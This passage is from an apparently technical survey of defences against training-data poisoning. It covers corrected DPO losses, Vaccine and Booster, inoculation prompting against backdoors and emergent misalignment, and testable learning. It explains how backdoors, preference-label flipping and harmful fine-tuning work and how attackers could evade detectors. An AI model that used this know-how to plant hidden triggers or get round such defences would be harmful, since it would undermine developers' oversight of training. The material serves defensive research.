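| Defence | Model | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Filter told how the attack works | GPT-4.1 | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
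| Paraphrasing every answer | GPT-4.1 | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |
| Random removal | GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | GPT-4.1 Mini | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

These failures are a reason to consider changing the training procedure instead. However, the datasets in the main tests consisted entirely of poison, so Sever and trimmed-loss training would have no clean examples to keep. If models were trained on separate parts of the data and then voted, every model would learn the same bias.

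The effect of this attack depends on the share of poisoned examples, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. One plausible reason is again that the bias has no trigger, so clean answers can counteract it. A defender who doesn't know which kind of poison to expect can't assume that a small share or a small count is harmless.

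### Correcting a preference loss for flipped labels

After fine-tuning on example conversations, developers often train a model on preferences. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. An attacker who can swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels makes DPO raise the relative probability of the worse answer instead.

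Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected the loss for swaps that happen at random. Let ℓ be the loss for a pair as recorded, ℓ′ the loss with the labels swapped, and η the flip rate, meaning the probability that a recorded pair is the wrong way round. The corrected loss is

((1 − η) · ℓ − η · ℓ′) / (1 − 2η)

With a flip rate of 10%, this is 1.125ℓ − 0.125ℓ′. Suppose the loss for a pair is 0.2 in the correct order and 1.7 in the wrong one. If the record is correct, the corrected loss is 1.125 × 0.2 − 0.125 × 1.7 = 0.0125. If the labels are swapped, it is 1.125 × 1.7 − 0.125 × 0.2 = 1.8875. Nine pairs of the correct kind for every swapped one give an average of

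0.9 × 0.0125 + 0.1 × 1.8875 = 0.2

This equals the loss on clean data, whereas ordinary DPO's loss would average 0.35. The method cancels the effect of wrong labels across many pairs without identifying which labels are wrong, so it needs more data as the flip rate η grows. According to the theory, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

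In a test on film reviews, the researchers flipped 40% of 10,000 preference pairs at random and trained a model to write positive reviews. The average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean data. Label smoothing, an older method that adds ηℓ′ instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. They also used the corrected loss to train a separate model that scores answers, then trained the language model to earn high scores from it. This raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

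The correction assumes that every pair has the same chance of being wrong and that the defender knows this chance. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing η by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. As with Sever's settings, this may fail if the held-out data are poisoned too.

As with the relabelled birds, an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm than one who flips them at random. If 10% of the pairs concern medical advice and the attacker flips all their labels, the overall flip rate is 10%, but no correctly labelled medical pairs remain to cancel the flipped ones.

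The correction even strengthens the push towards the wrong medical answers. In DPO, the weight on a pair's gradient starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the model learns the recorded preference. At η = 10%, the corrected loss adds 0.125 to this weight for every pair, whether its label is right or wrong. The weight therefore starts at 0.625 and never falls below 0.125, so training keeps pushing towards the wrong answers after the model has learned to prefer them.

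A backdoor has the same structure, because the attacker flips only pairs that contain the trigger. But Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked for all requests. That limit was found with the ordinary training process, and nothing about the corrected loss suggests that it would be higher.

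### Rehearsing harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. If a customer's data pairs harmful requests with answers that comply, the model may stop refusing such requests. Wang and Luan group this attack with poisoning because both insert malicious examples into the training data. The company can try to prepare the model for the attack during alignment training, when it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

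Tiansheng Huang and colleagues introduced two methods of this kind in 2024. Vaccine starts from the idea that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's internal representations of requests it used to handle safely. It works much like adversarial training, but changes these representations instead of the input:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests paired with safe answers, and find the direction in which a shift in the representations would raise the loss most.
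2. Shift them in that direction by a fixed distance.
3. Update the parameters so that the model still gives the safe answers despite the shift.

Vaccine doesn't need examples of harmful answers, but each update takes two passes through the network instead of one. It assumes that the simulated shift in the model's representations resembles the one that real fine-tuning will cause. A customer who trains for longer may shift the representations further than the simulation did.

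Booster simulates the attack itself and needs a set of harmful examples. Let H(θ) be the loss on those examples at parameters θ, and let θ* be the parameters after one simulated step that lowers H. Booster minimises

alignment loss + λ · (H(θ) − H(θ*))

The term in brackets is the progress an attacker would make in one step, and λ sets its weight. Keeping this term small makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the finished model, so harmful fine-tuning should start slowly.

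But the flat region may be small. Suppose harmful fine-tuning would normally lower H by 0.2 per step, and Booster reduces this to 0.01 for the first 20 steps only. Ten steps then lower H by 0.1 instead of 2, but forty steps lower it by 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 instead of 8. An attacker who takes larger steps would leave the flat region sooner. A different kind of harmful example might also change the parameters in a direction the simulation never covered, just as the simulated patches described earlier gave uneven protection against other patches.

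The company applies both methods before the customer's data arrive, so it can't adjust them to the particular attack. Neither method provides a certificate for the fine-tuned model, because neither limits what the customer's training can do.

### Naming the trait to suppress

Inoculation prompting keeps the harmful answers in the training data but changes the instructions that come with them. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. The idea is that training changes the model's general behaviour less when the answers follow their instructions.

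Two groups published the method at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When every training example came with the instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English.

Another experiment tested a backdoor. The dataset had 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the request and 6,000 of secure code without it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger made the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an example of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning with a prompt that described an evil assistant who misbehaves only when the request contains an unusual token largely prevented this. The defender didn't need to know the trigger or which examples contained it.

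The defender had to know that there was a trigger and roughly what it did. Prompts that described an evil assistant without mentioning a trigger were much less effective. In another test, a prompt about writing code worked only if it mentioned that the code contained errors. A developer who expects malicious code would therefore probably miss a hidden preference for a country or politician.

The exact wording of the prompt also matters. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. They recommend choosing a prompt that strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour in the model before it is fine-tuned. In four of their five tests,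 how strongly a prompt did this correlated with its later success, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The remaining test used a model that had not learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts brought out the behaviour.

This way of choosing a prompt fails if the developer can't recognise the trait or the model refuses to show it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the original models refused. Its method instead trains a separate adapter to express the trait, but the developer still has to know what the trait is. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that vague prompts failed to suppress a preference for an animal passed on by subliminal learning, while more precise ones worked. It notes that precision may be impossible when nobody knows what form the misalignment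 takes.

Inoculation prompts seem to do little harm when there is no attack. Wichers and colleagues added them to clean data and found no significant loss of task performance, though one model became worse at following instructions. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to. The protection seemed to weaken with longer training.

More seriously, the trait may remain in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculated models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even harmless prompts with a similar form, or with the opposite meaning, could bring the behaviour back. Training a model on its own answers, or including written reasoning in the training examples, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

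Clarke and colleagues' work on clean data suggests why. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with an inoculation prompt that asked for the cheating, and mixed in honest answers with an ordinary prompt. Like the name Michael, the inoculation prompt then appeared with every bad example and none of the good ones. When the model trained on the bad examples alone, 6.7% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. When bad examples made up 20% of the mixture, 15.7% were. Under the ordinary prompt, the figure was 4.5%, close to the untrained model's rate.

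Adding the inoculation prompt to all the training data may suppress traits that developers want the model to learn, or make those traits depend on the prompt too, as *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) discusses. The paper's alternative, stratified inoculation, adds the prompt to only part of the data, but the model can then learn a trigger from the contrast between examples with the prompt and examples without it.

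*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) therefore replaces the written description with a new token that users can't type. In the main tests, typing the name of the trait made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after stratified inoculation, compared with at most 8% with the new token. The method worked less well on one of the three models, which showed the wanted trait in only 15% to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation. The method also failed on two other tasks.

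## Checking an assumption before relying on it

Inoculation prompting requires the developer to know which trait to suppress. Other defences need a description of the clean data or a number, such as the contamination fraction ε or the spread σ of the clean gradients. Often the defender can check these only against the dataset they received, which may already be poisoned.

### Numbers the data do not reveal

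Luo and Gao (2024) point out in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that nobody can work out ε from the data if the poison can take any form. A dataset that could have arisen with 5% poison could also have arisen with 10%, because the extra poison might look just like clean data. The data can therefore sometimes show that a guess for ε is too low, but never that it is high enough.

For some problems, an estimator can be used without knowing ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupted. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) run an existing estimator with a series of guesses for ε. Suppose guesses of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% give estimates of 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 4.0, with guaranteed errors of at most 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each guarantee holds only if the guess is at least ε. The last two estimates differ by 1.8, but if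 both guarantees held, they could differ by at most 0.75, so 2.5% is too low. The 5% estimate is compatible with the estimates from the two higher guesses, so the method returns 2.2. Its error is at most about three times what the estimator would guarantee if it were given the true ε. Jain and colleagues proved this for estimating quantities such as averages, but left open whether it holds for regression and gradient descent.

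A wrong guess about the fraction of corrupted data may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) corrupted 20% of a dataset and gave five estimators guesses from 1% to 46%. Four performed almost identically whatever the guess, and the fifth got worse when the guess was too low.

Knowing how accurate the estimate is turns out to be much harder. Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the defender knows only that ε is at most 5%. Luo and Gao proved that an interval which reliably contains the true average must have a length of at least the order of

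1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

where n is the number of examples. If ε is known, the order is 1/√n + ε. For a million examples with no poison, that is 0.001 if the defender knows the data are clean and 0.27 if not, ignoring constants. Halving the longer interval would take 10²⁴ examples.

With many parameters, computation becomes an obstacle too. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fast algorithm can estimate the average without knowing ε, but that a broad class of algorithms needs many examples to bound the error. In d dimensions, the number of examples needed for a confidence region of width 1/√m grows like d raised to a multiple of m, so halving the width quadruples the exponent.

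An unknown σ is easier to handle when ε is known. In the grid method of Gao and colleagues, σ mainly determines the grid spacing. The defender can first run a filter that stops after removing a fraction of the data determined by ε, then use the result to calculate a lower bound on σ and build the grid from that bound. An estimate of σ that is too low only makes the grid finer, so the error guarantee still holds.

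If both σ and ε are unknown, the guarantee can fail completely. In an earlier example, 99% of the gradients were 0 and 1% were 10. If the 1% are poison, σ is 0 and the true average is 0. If they are genuine, ε is 0 and the true average is 0.1. Since σ√ε is zero either way, a method with an error proportional to σ√ε would have to return both 0 and 0.1 from the same data. Jain and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no such method exists.

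*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies a weaker attacker, who can shift examples but cannot control the random noise in them. Even against this attacker, when ε and σ are both unknown, reliable intervals must be wide, no shorter than the order of σ/n^(1/8), or about 0.18σ for a million examples.

### Settings chosen with information a defender lacks

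Researchers often avoid these problems because they made the poison themselves. Sever's experiments could therefore use the true ε, and Zhu and colleagues could tell that their decoy needed exactly two blocks of layers.

A defence's settings can determine how well it works. *BackdoorBench* (2024) varied one important setting of each defence against two common backdoors at a 5% poisoning rate, and found that some defences performed best only at particular values. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) also found large variation across settings. It adds that setting aside clean data for tuning leaves less for defences that need it to repair the model.

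Some competitions give participants known clean and known poisoned models for tuning. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) objects that a defender with a known clean model could simply use it, and that tuning on known poisoned models assumes the real attack will be similar.

### A test that comes with a guarantee

A defender cannot check assumptions about the clean data just by measuring the trained model's error on fresh examples, as Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) explain in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*. If the error is 25%, the algorithm may have missed a nearly perfect rule because its assumption was false, or the assumption may be true and no rule of the permitted kind gets below 24%.

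They proposed pairing the learning algorithm with a test, an approach now known as testable learning. The pair must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- If the data pass the test, the learned rule's error is at most α above that of the best permitted rule, whatever distribution the data came from.
- If the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, the data pass.

The first condition prevents false assurance. The second rules out a test that rejects everything. Data that violate the assumption may still pass if the learner does well on them.

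This freedom is essential, because no finite sample can establish that data follow a bell curve. Suppose a quadrillion points are drawn from a bell curve and stored in a list, and a million examples are then drawn from that list. The examples would almost certainly contain no repeats and would look just like points drawn directly from the bell curve. Yet the list contains only finitely many values, so the distribution they came from is as far as possible from a bell curve in total variation distance.

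Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore test only the properties that their learner uses. For a flat boundary between two classes and inputs that should follow a standard bell curve, the test works as follows:

1. Reject the dataset if too many examples have an extreme value for any input, and otherwise discard the few that do.
2. Multiply input values together in every combination up to a chosen number of factors, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂², and average each product over the dataset.
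3. Compare these averages, called moments, with those of a bell curve. Reject the dataset if any differs by more than a small tolerance.

If a single input x follows a standard normal distribution, the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ should be 0, 1, 0 and 3. If 5% of the examples are poison at x = 4, the first two averages rise to 0.2 and 1.75, and the dataset fails the check. If half the inputs are −1 and half are 1, the averages are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so only the fourth differs from its expected value.

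The learner fits a polynomial to the labels. This works for a flat boundary if few inputs lie far from the centre and not too many lie in any thin slice. Matching enough moments guarantees both properties in every direction.

The test can require checking a very large number of averages. For a target α of 10%, the published version uses products of up to about 280,000 factors, ignoring constants. Even if products were limited to four factors, 100 inputs would give 4.6 million averages to check. The result shows what is possible in principle, but nobody could run this version on a real dataset.

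The test ignores labels, so flipping them cannot make the data fail the test, but the guarantee still holds when labels are flipped. Suppose a flat boundary classifies all the clean data correctly and an attacker flips 5% of the labels, so that the boundary is wrong on 5% of the received labels. With α = 1%, the learned boundary is wrong on at most 6% of them, so it differs from the correct one on at most 11% of inputs. A defender needs to know ε, the fraction of labels flipped, to calculate the 11%.

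### Corrupted inputs and noisy labels

An attacker who can change the inputs can use a few strange examples to make the data fail the test, which leaves the defender with no model. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) introduced tolerant tests, which must also accept data that is moderately close to the assumed distribution.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to any fixed log-concave distribution. It also gave a learner for data in which an attacker has replaced a share ε of the examples, both inputs and labels. The learner finds polynomials that are much larger on the data than they should be under the clean distribution, removes the examples responsible, and fits a polynomial to the rest. Its error is at most 2ε + α, and in general no learner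 can beat 2ε, as the six relabelled birds illustrated. The learner requires the distribution of the clean inputs, and its guarantee doesn't include a check that this distribution is correct.

The same paper covers datasets with more poison than clean data. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 examples to 1,000 clean ones, and the best permitted rule misclassifies 10% of the combined dataset. The error on clean data is then guaranteed to be at most 20% plus α. The defender has to supply a limit on the ratio of total to clean examples, so this guarantee also rests on an assumption about the attacker.

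*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to test assumptions about labels. Under Massart noise, each label flips independently, with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds a limit below a half. If the limit is 40%, a correct boundary should agree with at least about 60% of the labels in any large enough region. The defender fits a candidate boundary and checks that no other boundary could do noticeably better where the two disagree. Checking every alternative separately would take too long, so the test cuts the data into thin slices parallel to the candidate and uses moments within each slice.

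*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extended this to boundaries that do not pass through the centre of the data. The table compares running times for inputs of d values each, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and leaves out constants and smaller factors.

| Assumption about labels | Rule to learn | Learning alone | Learning with a test |
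|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat boundary | d^(1/α²) | d^(1/α²) |
| None | Convex region (one without dents) | d^(√d/α⁴) | Exponential in d |
| Massart noise, limit below a half | Boundary through the centre | Polynomial in d and 1/α | Polynomial in d and 1/α |
| Massart noise, limit below a half | Any flat boundary | d^(log(1/α)) | d to a power of log(1/α) |
| Every label is a coin flip | Boundary through the centre | Trivial | d^(1/α²) |

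The last row shows how testing can be harder than learning. If every label is a coin flip, all rules are equally good, so there is nothing to learn. But to certify that the labels are random, the test must rule out a hidden pattern, and some patterns are practically indistinguishable from coin flips.

Goel and colleagues suggest running the fast test first and using a slower learner only if the data fail it. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) calls such algorithms "self-certifying" and lists uses beyond learning, such as estimating the number of triangles in a network. Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, gives a learner that does not need the average or spread of the inputs, but it assumes log-concavity without checking it.

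All these tests compare the data with a distribution that someone can write down, so they offer little direct help with deep networks trained on photographs or web text.

### Evidence about attackers

No test of a dataset can show how many accounts an attacker controls, or whether the next attacker will cluster the poison or spread it out. Assumptions about the limits of an attacker's access have to rest on knowledge of how the data were collected. The best way to check an assumption about how poison behaves is to try to design an attack that violates it.

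Cinà and colleagues recommend evaluating a defence against an attacker with complete knowledge, even if real attackers would know less, because this shows the worst case. The attacker should also be free to choose the attack's settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers usually test detectors on backdoors made with default settings, which favour a strong backdoor and fast training. To avoid detection, an attacker could use less poison and a lower learning rate, and stop as soon as the backdoor worked. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) recommends testing defences against attackers who adjust their training to that of the honest participants.

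A fair test also needs an undefended model trained on the same adaptive poison. Without one, the attack's success rate may be low only because the attack was weak, as may have happened with the decoy defence. The defender should fix all settings before the attack and see no triggered test images. The test should also include simple attacks, since a defence that stops sophisticated ones may still miss them.

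By 2022, Cinà and colleagues had catalogued about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences in computer vision alone, and had matched defences with the attacks they were meant to stop. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 183 papers tested backdoor defences, a third of which act during training. Researchers had tested about 58% of the defences against an adaptive attacker, and the share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

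Over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. Most papers used between one and five attacks, mainly ones with false labels and visible triggers, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. Fewer than half of the papers reported accuracy on clean inputs, and most did not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

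Abad and colleagues then compared defences from all three stages themselves, with 2,798 completed runs. On ImageNet, only one defence, a filter applied before training, kept attack success at or below 1% while preserving accuracy. The others either failed to stop the backdoor or ruined the model. On CIFAR-100, a training-time defence called Trap and Replace cut average attack success to about 7% with one type of network but only to 51% with another. With another filter, one of the oldest attacks, a simple visible patch, still worked 93.8% of the time. Some of these failures may come from settings that suited smaller datasets, but a defender would have the same difficulty choosing new ones.

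### A checklist for Sever

Suppose a company wants to use Sever to train a linear spam filter on 100,000 emails, 50 from each of 2,000 users. Its staff have also collected and labelled some emails.

1. Set ε from what an attacker could control. If one person might run 20 of the accounts, ε is 1%, or 1,000 emails. The emails can't confirm this figure.
2. Measure σ on the staff's emails, using their gradients at each model that Sever fits. This checks only those models, whereas the theorem needs the limit to hold at every parameter setting.
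3. Run Sever on the staff's emails alone, where everything it removes is clean, and see which kinds of email it removes. On the full dataset, the proof allows it to discard 10,000 clean emails, which could include every email in a rare language.
4. Fix the settings, including the number of filtering rounds. Then give testers the data, the code and a budget of 1,000 poisoned emails, and ask them to find poison with a near-zero gradient at the first fit. Poison like this got past two rounds of filtering on the Enron data.
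5. Train an undefended filter on the same poison. If its error barely rises, the attack was too weak to tell the company anything about Sever.
6. Test for backdoors separately, because Sever's theorem limits only the average loss.
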